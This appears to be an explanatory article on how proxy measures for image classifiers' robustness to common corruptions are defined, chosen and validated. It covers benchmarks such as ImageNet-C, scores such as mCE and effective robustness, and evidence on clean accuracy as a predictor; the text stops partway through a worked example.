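# Proxy measures for image classifiers' robustness to corruptions: how they are chosen and validated

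## What is corruption robustness, and why use a proxy for it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Nearly all classifiers today are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs, and they work best on photographs that resemble their training data. Their accuracy drops when a picture is noisy, out of focus, foggy or heavily compressed, often even when a person could still easily name the object. Researchers call such a change a corruption if it does not alter the correct label and was not designed to fool a particular model.

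Some classifiers lose far more accuracy than others on corrupted images. The direct way to measure this loss is to corrupt a large set of test images and count the errors. Since about 2019, researchers have also looked for simpler quantities that predict the result of that test, such as accuracy on clean images or the size of gradients inside the network. Such a quantity is called a proxy measure, or proxy, and the robustness score it should predict is called the outcome. Most of the evidence for proxies is correlational. Researchers compute the proxy and the outcome for a set of trained models and check whether the two rise and fall together. The strength of this evidence depends first of all on which outcome they used.

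### Average case and worst case

The usual definition comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Let $f$ be the classifier, $(x,y)$ an image and its correct label from the distribution $D$ of clean images, and $c$ a corruption from a set $C$. Corruption robustness is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right].$$

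Corruption robustness is the share of corrupted test images that a classifier gets right, averaged over corruptions. Ideally, the average would weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. That frequency depends on the camera, the place and the weather, so in practice a benchmark lists some corruptions and weights them equally.

Adversarial robustness, the better-known notion, is a classifier's worst-case accuracy when an adversary picks the most harmful change for that particular classifier within a small size limit. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points out that common corruptions preserve the true label even when they are large by the usual pixel-by-pixel measures of distance. Fog, for example, alters nearly every pixel, by far more than the adversary's limit normally allows. A guarantee about small changes therefore does not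 cover fog, and a classifier with good average accuracy in fog may still fail on a tiny, well-chosen change.

### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

To estimate the average, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied 15 types of synthetic corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
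- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type of corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 corruptions in all. Where possible, the corruption also varies from image to image, so no two pictures have the same fog. The corrupted images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG corruption.

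The benchmark tests a model on unfamiliar corruptions only if the model did not train on them. An earlier version of the paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, barred training on any of its 75 corruptions. The 2019 version only discourages this and asks researchers to state whether they did it. Other distortions, such as uniform noise, are allowed, as are standard cropping and mirroring. Four extra corruption types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) are available for tuning and do not count toward the main score.

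CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. The dataset's page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), describes 10,000 test images at each severity of each corruption. Networks for such small images train quickly, so a research group can train hundreds of them and look for correlations among many measures. The results call for caution, because the 2018 version of the benchmark paper reported that scores on corrupted 32-by-32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones. The 2019 version still provided CIFAR-10-C.

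Corruptions with the same severity number can differ in difficulty. AlexNet, the 2012 network that the benchmark uses as its baseline, misclassifies 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise and 56.5% of images with altered brightness, averaged over the five severities. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) added six sensor and transmission faults, including dead pixels, to four corruptions from the older benchmark. Even after recalibration, the new faults were often harsher at severity 5 than the old corruptions were.

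### Several scores, several rankings

Hendrycks and Dietterich dealt with unequal difficulty by dividing by AlexNet's errors. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100% by construction and lower is better. Since mCE counts errors, a good proxy for robustness should correlate with it negatively.

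A classifier can earn a low mCE simply by being accurate in general. To isolate the decline, they also defined a relative corruption error, which subtracts the error on clean images first:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}.$$

The relative mCE is the average of the relative corruption error over the 15 corruption types. Lower is better for both mCE and relative mCE, but the two scores can rank the same pair of models differently. VGG-19, a deeper network from 2014, does better than AlexNet on mCE (88.9 to 100) but worse on relative mCE (122.9 to 100). It makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images, but its accuracy drops more between clean and corrupted images. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, had an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE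 of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from this that the gains from AlexNet to ResNet were mostly gains in accuracy.

The same split appears among later models. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) re-tested many published networks with one procedure. ResNet-50 did better than DenseNet-121 on mCE (68.0 against 72.1) but worse on the relative score (98.3 against 93.2). In the 2019 paper, ResNet-50 did worse on both. The results probably differ because the two papers tested different sets of ResNet-50 weights, with a clean accuracy of 80.1% in the survey and 76.1% in the earlier paper. A network's robustness therefore depends on its weights as well as its architecture.

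A third score is the robustness ratio, the average accuracy on corrupted images divided by clean accuracy:

$$\text{robustness ratio}=\frac{\text{accuracy on corrupted images}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

*Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models* (Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) used it as the outcome for a proxy based on how a network's internal features cluster. The paper averages accuracy over 19 corruption types, the main 15 and the four extra ones. Four of its twelve models show how much the choice matters. In the table, the last two columns are calculated from the first two.

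| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Drop (points) | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4 | 20.2 | 36.2 | 0.36 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6 | 29.6 | 42.0 | 0.41 |
| DeiT-tiny | 74.5 | 47.0 | 27.5 | 0.63 |
| PolyNet | 81.0 | 48.3 | 32.7 | 0.60 |

PolyNet is a large convolutional network, which slides learned filters across the image. DeiT-tiny is a transformer, which relates patches of the image to one another, and has about a sixteenth as many parameters. PolyNet is 1.3 points more accurate on corrupted images, so it is more robust by that measure, but DeiT-tiny is more robust by the ratio. The two measures of decline can also rank models differently. AlexNet loses fewer points than VGG-16, but VGG-16 keeps a larger fraction of its accuracy.

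Which score to prefer depends on the question. Someone choosing a model to install in a camera wants correct answers, and PolyNet gives slightly more of them. Testing whether a way of building networks helps against corruptions in particular requires taking clean accuracy out of the comparison. The ratio is one way to do this, but a classifier that guesses at random on both clean and corrupted images gets a perfect ratio of 1. Another way is to use effective robustness, the accuracy above what clean accuracy predicts. Papers also differ in which corruptions they average over. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) reports plain average accuracy over 19 types, without dividing by AlexNet's results. A proxy that correlates well with one of these outcomes may correlate poorly with another.

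### Why not just run the test?

A proxy can save work, but this is a weak reason to use one for a single finished model. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) lists 50,000 images per corruption type for the ImageNet test. With 15 types and five severities, that makes 3.75 million images, or 75 passes over the validation set, which is inconvenient but manageable. The work begins to matter when someone wants a score at every stage of a training run, or for thousands of candidate architectures, or in a field such as medical imaging where nobody has yet built a corrupted test set. Some proxies also require a lot of computation. One of the two clustering methods that Ho and colleagues used requires an approximate solution to an NP-hard problem, and they ran it on a subset of the images.

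A better reason to use a proxy is that no list of corruptions is complete. Wang and colleagues describe several later sets meant to fill the gaps: ImageNet-C̄, with ten corruptions chosen to look unlike the original ones; ImageNet-3DCC, which accounts for the geometry of the scene; and CCC, which combines corruptions in pairs and varies them over time. They still expect real conditions to be more varied than the benchmarks. A property of the network itself might indicate how it handles corruptions that nobody has listed, though researchers can only check this against listed ones.

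Another danger is that researchers tune their methods to the test. After 2019, many groups proposed new data augmentations (ways of altering training images) and reported large gains on ImageNet-C. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how similar each augmentation was to each test corruption and found that similarity correlated with good performance. When they tested recent augmentations on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, robustness fell significantly. Ho and colleagues give this kind of overfitting to a fixed test set as their main reason for wanting a proxy. This is a fair argument, though researchers can tune to a proxy as well.

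Training data from the web has since made the problem worse. ImageNet consists of fairly clean photographs, so blur and noise were new to models trained only on it. LAION, a collection of captioned images from the internet, already contains blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that a LAION-trained model's high ImageNet-C score may reflect exposure to the corruptions rather than an ability to handle new ones. They built six deliberately artificial distortions, such as replacing tiles of the image with small pictures of similar colour. Across nine LAION-trained models, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points on their set, compared with about 10 on other common test sets. A proxy validated on ImageNet-trained models may therefore have predicted something that ImageNet-C scores no longer measure in newer models. Where models'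 scores are close together, any proxy also has little variation to predict. ImageNet-C is still widely used in 2026.

The last reason for using a proxy is to understand why a model fails, since a test set shows only that it fails, for example in fog. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) lists the main attempts at an explanation: whether a model relies on texture or shape, how it responds to low and high spatial frequencies (coarse and fine detail), and how thick its decision boundary is (roughly, the width of the zone separating one class from another). Each of these gives a number that then serves as a proxy. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) compares such numbers to blood pressure and cholesterol, which helped doctors predict disease well before anyone understood the biology.

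### What a proxy is for

People want proxies for three different jobs, and evidence that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

A developer choosing the most robust of ten candidate networks needs only their order, so rank correlations are the natural statistics for judging a proxy. Spearman's coefficient replaces each value with its rank and measures how closely the two sets of ranks follow a straight line. Kendall's coefficient, written $\tau$, is the number of model pairs that the proxy orders correctly minus the number it orders incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so a proxy that gets 59 right and seven wrong has a $\tau$ of 52/66, or 0.79. Both coefficients range from −1, for a reversed order, to 1, for the same order. The developer needs a high coefficient among models like the ten candidates, since no special measure is needed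 to tell AlexNet from a modern transformer.

*Estimating an accuracy.* An operator deciding whether a classifier is safe to use in rain needs a figure in percentage points. Papers usually report Pearson's $r$, which measures how closely the points in a plot of proxy against outcome lie to a straight line, also from −1 to 1. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the outcome that a fitted line accounts for. With a single proxy and an ordinary least-squares line, it is the square of $r$, so an $r$ of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Even a proxy with a high $R^2$ can make errors large enough to matter. The robustness ratios of the twelve models that Ho and colleagues tested have a standard deviation of about 0.10. A proxy with an $R^2$ of 0.9 on them would typically be off by about 0.03, which is roughly the gap between DeiT-tiny and PolyNet. The useful evidence for this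 purpose is the size of the error on models that were not used to fit the line.

A proxy can also suggest what to train for. But a correlation between some property and robustness doesn't show that building in the property will make a model robust, because a third factor, such as better training data, may produce both. Testing this requires training otherwise identical models with and without the property and comparing their robustness to corruptions. Wang and colleagues mention one method for building in a property, JaFR, which adds a training penalty so that the network's output depends more on the low spatial frequencies of the image. It improved robustness to high-frequency corruptions but somewhat reduced robustness to low-frequency ones, a tradeoff that an average over all corruptions could hide.

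### What a proxy needs

Proxies also differ in what they require, and this limits what they can predict. The most demanding kind requires unlabeled images with the corruption of interest. It uses signs such as the model's confidence in its answers to try to estimate accuracy under that corruption, but it can't do this for conditions that have not yet occurred, because there are no images to use.

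Other proxies need probe images, which researchers construct to isolate one property. For example, they can test whether a model relies on shape or texture by showing it a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. They can also measure its sensitivity to one spatial frequency by adding faint stripes at that frequency to ordinary photographs. A further group of proxies is computed from the model's weights or from its gradients, which measure how fast the output or the training loss changes as the pixels change. Computing these requires access to the network itself, which a company that offers only a web interface does not give. Gradients also require some ordinary images.

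The least demanding proxies need only clean images, usually with labels. Chou and colleagues compared many proxies, all of this kind, most of which describe how the images of each class are spread out in the network's last layer of features. Some worked well for a different task, in which a pretrained network supplies features for classes it was not trained to recognise. Choosing between two sets of published weights by these measures gave the better set in 73% of comparisons, against 37% for clean accuracy. The relation did not hold on CIFAR-10-C, where the strongest predictor of accuracy on corrupted images was clean accuracy, although Chou and colleagues add that it does not always work.

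## How well does clean accuracy predict corruption robustness?

Clean accuracy is the easiest proxy to obtain, since nearly every published model comes with a figure for it. It also predicts corruption robustness to some extent, because robustness is often measured as accuracy on corrupted images, and a classifier that recognises few clean images will not recognise many foggy ones. Another proxy is useful only if it predicts something that clean accuracy misses. How much clean accuracy misses depends on the corruption, the models and the source of the clean test images.

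### The trend line

Miller, Taori and colleagues carried out the largest early study of this relationship in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They trained models on one dataset and measured their accuracy on ordinary test images and on images that differed systematically from the training data. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift, and corruption is one kind. The study included more than 3,000 models, 1,895 of them trained on CIFAR-10. They ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which work directly on pixels, to modern convolutional networks.

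Plotting one accuracy against the other gives a curve if the models vary widely, because accuracy cannot go above 100%. Miller and colleagues therefore rescaled both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. A gain from 84% to 97.7% thus counts as much as a gain from 50% to 84%. On this scale many of the plots were close to a straight line,

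$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{clean accuracy})+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the shift but not on the model.

Clean accuracy best predicted accuracy on new photographs. On CIFAR-10.2, a later test set built to resemble the CIFAR-10 original, the linear fit had an $R^2$ of 0.997. Among the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, fog had an $R^2$ of 0.990 across 790 models, and brightness had 0.940 across 519. The fits for snow, frost, defocus blur, spatter, elastic distortion and saturation were also close, all with an $R^2$ above 0.94.

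Most ordinary training choices changed a model's accuracy on corrupted images about as much as their effect on clean accuracy would predict. For fog, Miller and colleagues varied the depth and learning rate of a ResNet, tested it after each of 350 passes through the training data, and cut the training set from 50,000 images to as few as 1,000. The linear fit between clean accuracy and accuracy in fog kept an $R^2$ above 0.99.

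Even with an $R^2$ of 0.94, networks typically fall about a quarter of the outcome's standard deviation from the fitted line. In a collection this varied, that error can be larger than the difference between two good networks.

For several other CIFAR-10-C corruptions, accuracy on corrupted images did not follow a linear trend with clean accuracy. Gaussian noise was among the worst, with an $R^2$ of 0.44, so clean accuracy explained less than half of the variation. Many corruptions followed a linear trend more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and Miller and colleagues did not find out why. A proxy that predicts robustness better than clean accuracy on small images may therefore have much less room to do so on large ones.

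### Why there should be a line, and why noise breaks it

Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation in a simplified setting with two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$. Images of each class are points scattered evenly in all directions around a centre, $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers according to the sign of $\theta^\top x$. Its clean accuracy is

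$$\mathrm{acc}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\|\theta\|\sigma}\right),$$

so the probit of its accuracy is the separation between the class centre and the decision boundary, measured in standard deviations.

The shift now changes the centre to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these into the formula gives

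$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The second differs between classifiers, but a random direction in $d$ dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, so this term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. An image has thousands of pixel values, so the models end up close to the line. With $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, the values in one of the paper's simulations, a clean accuracy of 80% predicts a shifted accuracy of about 72%, and 90% predicts about 82%.

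One of the argument's two conditions is that the classifier is independent of the shift's direction. Training data that contain information about the shift can violate this condition and lift a model above the line. Augmentations that resemble the test corruptions would do this, as would web photographs that are already noisy or blurred.

The other condition concerns covariance, which describes how much images vary in each direction of pixel space and how pixel values vary together. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance within a class of clean images. If the shift merely multiplies $\Sigma$ by a constant, the line survives. Gaussian noise instead adds the same variance $s^2$ in every direction, and the two accuracies become

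$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta+s^2\|\theta\|^2}}\right).$$

The extra term depends on the weights. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike, so clean images vary little in the directions that correspond to fine detail. A classifier can put large weights on those directions with little effect on its clean accuracy, but noise will then reduce its accuracy sharply. Another classifier with the same clean accuracy but smaller weights will lose less accuracy under noise. Ridge regularisation improves robustness in the simplified setting because it penalises large weights.

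Miller and colleagues tested the idea on real images by replacing ordinary Gaussian noise with noise that had the same covariance as CIFAR-10. The $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Because the two kinds of noise were of similar strength, this result supports covariance as one cause of the broken trend. It does not explain why fog gives a good linear fit, which they leave as an open question.

### Effective robustness

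If a line fits well, a model's distance from it measures the robustness that clean accuracy does not predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already given this distance a name, effective robustness, and a definition:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

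Here $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy on shifted data expected of a model with clean accuracy $x$. They estimated it from 78 standard ImageNet models, trained without any special method for robustness. They fitted the line after a logit transformation, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which has much the same effect as the probit.

In one published example, model A falls from 80% accuracy on clean images to 75% on shifted ones, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. Calculating their expected accuracy on shifted images requires a line relating clean to shifted accuracy, which we assume here has slope 1 and intercept −1 on the logit scale. For model A, the logit of 0.80 is 1.39, so the line predicts 0.39, which converts back to an expected accuracy of 59.5%. Model A is therefore 15.5 points above expectation. Model B's expected accuracy is 76.8%, so it falls 0.8 points short. Model B still classifies more shifted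 images correctly than model A, but its higher clean accuracy accounts for the whole advantage.

The same line shows a weakness of the robustness ratio, which divides corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy. A model on the line with 60% clean accuracy gets 35.6% of shifted images right, a ratio of 0.59. A model on the line with 90% clean accuracy has a ratio of 0.85. The ratio makes the second model look much more robust, although both have an effective robustness of zero. Because the ratio still depends on clean accuracy, a proxy that merely tracks clean accuracy can correlate well with the ratio.

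A model can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate on shifted images than an ordinary model. Taori and colleagues tested models' consistency across neighbouring video frames. Adversarially trained models, which learn from images altered on purpose to make them err, averaged 6.7 points above the line. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the ordinary ResNet-50. They were above the line because their clean accuracy had fallen so far that the line predicted even lower shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy itself.

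In an evaluation of 204 ImageNet models, differences in architecture alone gave little robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicted. Several models with special training, however, were much more accurate on corrupted images than their clean accuracy predicted. A better proxy would need to predict this extra robustness, called effective robustness. It carried over poorly to new photographs. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set.

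### A test of many proxies at once

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) examined which measurements predict accuracy under a shift, and whether any of them adds predictive information beyond clean accuracy. They took nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet, including convolutional networks and transformers, and fine-tuned them on new tasks, meaning they continued the training on data for those tasks. They produced more than 31,000 networks by varying the learning rate, training time, augmentation and amount of data, and by training either the whole network or only its last layer.

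The data came from 36 datasets grouped into ten tasks. Datasets within a task have the same classes but different images, for example photographs, sketches and clip art of the same objects. Training on one dataset and testing on another gave 172 pairs. Nearly all of the shifts between paired datasets are natural, meaning that the researchers did not alter the images to create them. The researchers also applied 17 synthetic corruptions at five severities to each clean test set, and used the resulting error as a candidate predictor.

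The other candidates were:

- clean error
- negative log-likelihood, which penalises a model for giving the correct class a low probability
- calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right
- error under small adversarial attacks
- a measure of how unevenly the model treats two automatically chosen groups of images

For each pair of datasets, Wenzel and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation between a candidate measure and the error on the shifted data, then averaged these correlations with equal weight for every task. Pooling all the networks into one plot would have been misleading, because some datasets are harder than others and those differences alone could produce a trend. The average is a score for how predictive a measure is, not a single correlation.

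Clean error had the highest score of any measure taken on a single dataset, 0.49, and error on corrupted images came close with 0.44. To test whether other measures added information beyond clean error, Wenzel and colleagues fitted a line predicting shifted error from clean error in each pair, then correlated each candidate with the residuals (the part the line did not explain). The score for corrupted error fell to 0.01, and adversarial error and negative log-likelihood also added little or nothing.

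Two measurements still improved the prediction after the adjustment. Error on other shifted datasets from the same task predicted better than clean error, and it still added significant information. For a network trained on photographs and intended for sketches, that would mean testing it on paintings and clip art. This is a good way to choose a model, but it requires labelled images from other shifts, and the point of a proxy is to avoid needing those. The original network's clean accuracy on ImageNet also helped, but its accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet added little more.

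A score of 0.49 is far from the near-perfect lines of the earlier work because the relationship varied between tasks. Some tasks gave a clear line, but in others, networks with almost the same clean accuracy, usually close to 100%, had very different accuracies on shifted data. On a set of wildlife-camera datasets, the networks either failed on the new locations regardless of their clean accuracy or scattered without any pattern. Higher clean accuracy did not systematically go with lower shifted accuracy in any of the 172 pairs, so choosing the most accurate model was never harmful as a general policy, though it sometimes didn't help.

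The main outcome in Wenzel and colleagues' study was natural shift, so it gives only indirect evidence about predicting corruption robustness. The score between clean error and corrupted error was 0.68, higher than the 0.49 for natural shift. Clean accuracy is thus a stronger baseline for corruptions, though ranking models by clean error and by corrupted error still gives considerably different results. Wenzel and colleagues did not report which measures improve the prediction of corrupted error once clean error is held fixed, as a proxy for corruption robustness must.

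They did find a strong link between adversarial error and corrupted error, and they recommend studying adversarial robustness to anyone who cares about synthetic corruptions. That recommendation goes further than their evidence supports, because their attacks were tiny. The attack sizes were 0.001 and 0.02, measured by straight-line distance between images, where Taori and colleagues had used 0.1 and 0.5. Attacks that weak change few of a classifier's answers, so adversarial error will be close to clean error. Much of the link may therefore exist because adversarial and corrupted error both track clean accuracy. A factor analysis of the same data, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind many measurements, is consistent with this explanation, because one factor accounted for most of the variation in clean, corrupted and adversarial error.

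### Which clean images?

Measuring effective robustness requires a clean test set. Choosing one is easy when every model has learned from the same data, but harder when the comparison includes CLIP models, which learn to match web images with their captions and can then classify images without training on the benchmark. These models had seemed exceptionally robust, far above the line for ImageNet-trained networks.

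*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that much of this advantage came from the choice of clean test set used to draw the line. The paper compared ImageNet-trained models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. With ImageNet as the clean test set, the YFCC models mostly had higher ImageNetV2 accuracy than ImageNet models with the same clean accuracy. When the clean test set was instead built from YFCC images, with labels derived automatically from the captions, the ImageNet models mostly had the higher ImageNetV2 accuracy for a given clean accuracy.

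Both results have the same cause. A model does relatively badly on clean images that come from somebody else's training data. Its low clean score lowers the expected shifted accuracy, and an unremarkable result then looks like robustness. The remedy is to hold both clean accuracies fixed. Shi and colleagues replaced the line with a plane,

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b,$$

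where $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two clean test sets. They repeated the comparison with models trained on 15 million images from LAION, another web collection. The table gives effective robustness in percentage points, averaged over four naturally shifted test sets.

| Comparison | Models | ImageNet as the only clean test | Both clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet-trained | −1.57 | 0.07 |
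| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC-trained | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet-trained | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION-trained | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The plane also fitted much better where the shift was large. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, $R^2$ rose from 0.216 to 0.982 in the LAION comparison. The advantage of published CLIP models trained on LAION, which were not used to fit the plane, shrank from 39.8 points above expectation on ImageNet-R to 7.5.

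Shi and colleagues did not test synthetic corruptions, but the problem should carry over in part. ImageNet-C consists of altered ImageNet pictures, so both the clean and the corrupted test images come from a source unfamiliar to a web-trained model. The model's clean accuracy is then a poor guide to its accuracy on images like its own training data. In a plot that mixes ImageNet-trained and web-trained models, a relation between a proxy and effective robustness can reflect only differences in training data. Using the plane also requires knowing every model's training data, which rules out many commercial models.

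### When the trend fails or reverses

In newer work, clean accuracy is still a strong explanation for robustness. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on shifts that gradually increase in strength, and finds that larger models lose less accuracy. It attributes this to their better clean accuracy rather than their number of parameters. The evidence is a partial correlation between model size and accuracy under shift, with clean accuracy held fixed.

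The trend can also break for several reasons, including bad training labels. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows, with experiments and a mathematical analysis, that the positive relation can fail when a model fits its mislabelled training examples perfectly and the images also contain nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct label. Memorising the wrong labels can make the model more sensitive to those features. This lowers accuracy only slightly on clean test images, but more when a shift alters the features. The proof covers a restricted class of models, but the experiments used realistic datasets. Large web collections tend to have noisy labels, so the concern applies to current practice.

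Clean accuracy is also a weak guide among pruned networks, which have lost many of their weights, and among CLIP models.

The relationship between clean accuracy and another measure of performance can change as models improve. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examined how well 56 models recognise that an image belongs to none of the known classes. Among models with clean accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of an ordinary ResNet-50, higher accuracy went with better detection (Spearman correlation 0.38). Most of these models were adversarially trained. Among the more accurate models, the correlation was close to zero (−0.08). A single correlation over all 56 models hid this change. This result is not about corruptions, but it is a reason to check how well clean accuracy works as a baseline separately among the best models, which are the ones people want to choose between.

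The strongest challenge to clean accuracy as a proxy comes from Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025). In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they argue that many benchmarks show a linear relationship between clean accuracy and accuracy on shifted data because they leave out the shifts that would break it. For example, a model can learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. This spurious correlation raises clean accuracy and does harm only if the test includes cows in other places. If a benchmark has no such cases, clean accuracy will look like a reliable predictor of robustness.

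Averaging over a whole test set can hide groups of images on which models with higher clean accuracy do worse. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, an algorithm that searches a shifted test set for such groups. It found some with recognisable common content in test sets where the overall trend was positive. In a chest X-ray example from MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, models that made better diagnoses overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity. Wenzel and colleagues saw no such reversal in any of their 172 dataset pairs, but they looked only at whole datasets.

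Synthetic corruptions leave a cow on its grass, so ImageNet-C does not test whether a model relies on the grass to recognize the cow. Reliance on fine texture is a similar shortcut that can reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C. If texture helps a model classify clean photographs and noise destroys it, relying on it more can raise clean accuracy and lower accuracy under noise. Averaging over corruptions can also hide this, since CIFAR-10-C combines fog, where clean accuracy predicts corrupted accuracy almost perfectly, with Gaussian noise, where it explains less than half of the variation.

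## How is a candidate proxy chosen and tested?

There are many candidates for a proxy that improves on clean accuracy. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures for predicting ordinary generalization, meaning accuracy on new images of the same kind as the training images. If 40 useless measures each had a 5% chance of a "significant" correlation with robustness, about two of them would show one. Researchers can reduce the risk of choosing such a measure by screening candidates before they look at any correlations, and by using tests that a measure is unlikely to pass by chance.

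### What makes a quantity worth testing

A good candidate proxy has a mechanism that explains how the property it measures makes errors on corrupted images more or less likely. For example, the earlier argument was that large weights on fine detail make a classifier vulnerable to noise. That argument gives no reason to expect more errors in fog, which mostly changes broad shading. A measure of sensitivity to fine detail should therefore correlate much more strongly with accuracy under noise than with accuracy in fog. If a researcher finds the opposite, the proposed mechanism is probably wrong.

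The proxy should be easier to run than the full corruption test, unless it has some other advantage. It should also not use the corruptions whose effects it is meant to predict. A score computed on images with Gaussian noise will correlate with accuracy under Gaussian noise, but the two are partly the same measurement.

Comparing proxy values across architectures is harder. Multiplying every weight and bias in a network's last layer by ten changes none of its predictions, since the same class still gets the highest score, but it makes the gradients of those scores ten times as large. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions and have very different values of a proxy. Some measures also may not apply to certain architectures. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) left out networks with connections that skip layers, such as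 ResNets, because it was unclear whether many of the measures applied to them.

A proxy should also rank the models in nearly the same order when researchers recompute it on another sample of images or retrain the models from different random starting weights. Small changes in training can shift or reverse a measure, and *Position* (2025) argues that many measures of ordinary generalization are fragile in this way.

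Many proxies have free parameters, and researchers should fix these before they see the robustness scores, because the choice can change the sign of the correlation they report. Sharpness, for example, measures how much a network's loss rises when its weights change slightly, so researchers must choose the size of the change. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tried several sizes on CLIP models further trained on ImageNet. For one version of sharpness, the Kendall correlation with generalization to ImageNet-R was −0.36 at a size of 0.001, −0.02 at 0.002 and 0.26 at 0.004.

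Chou and colleagues first designed their measures, then looked for patterns among networks they had trained on CIFAR-10. They then applied the resulting rule to published ImageNet networks that they had not used to find it.

### Is the correlation more than chance?

Six invented networks illustrate what each test detects. Each pair below gives a network's proxy value, then its accuracy on corrupted images in percent.

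- Family A: (1, 50), (2, 48), (3, 46)
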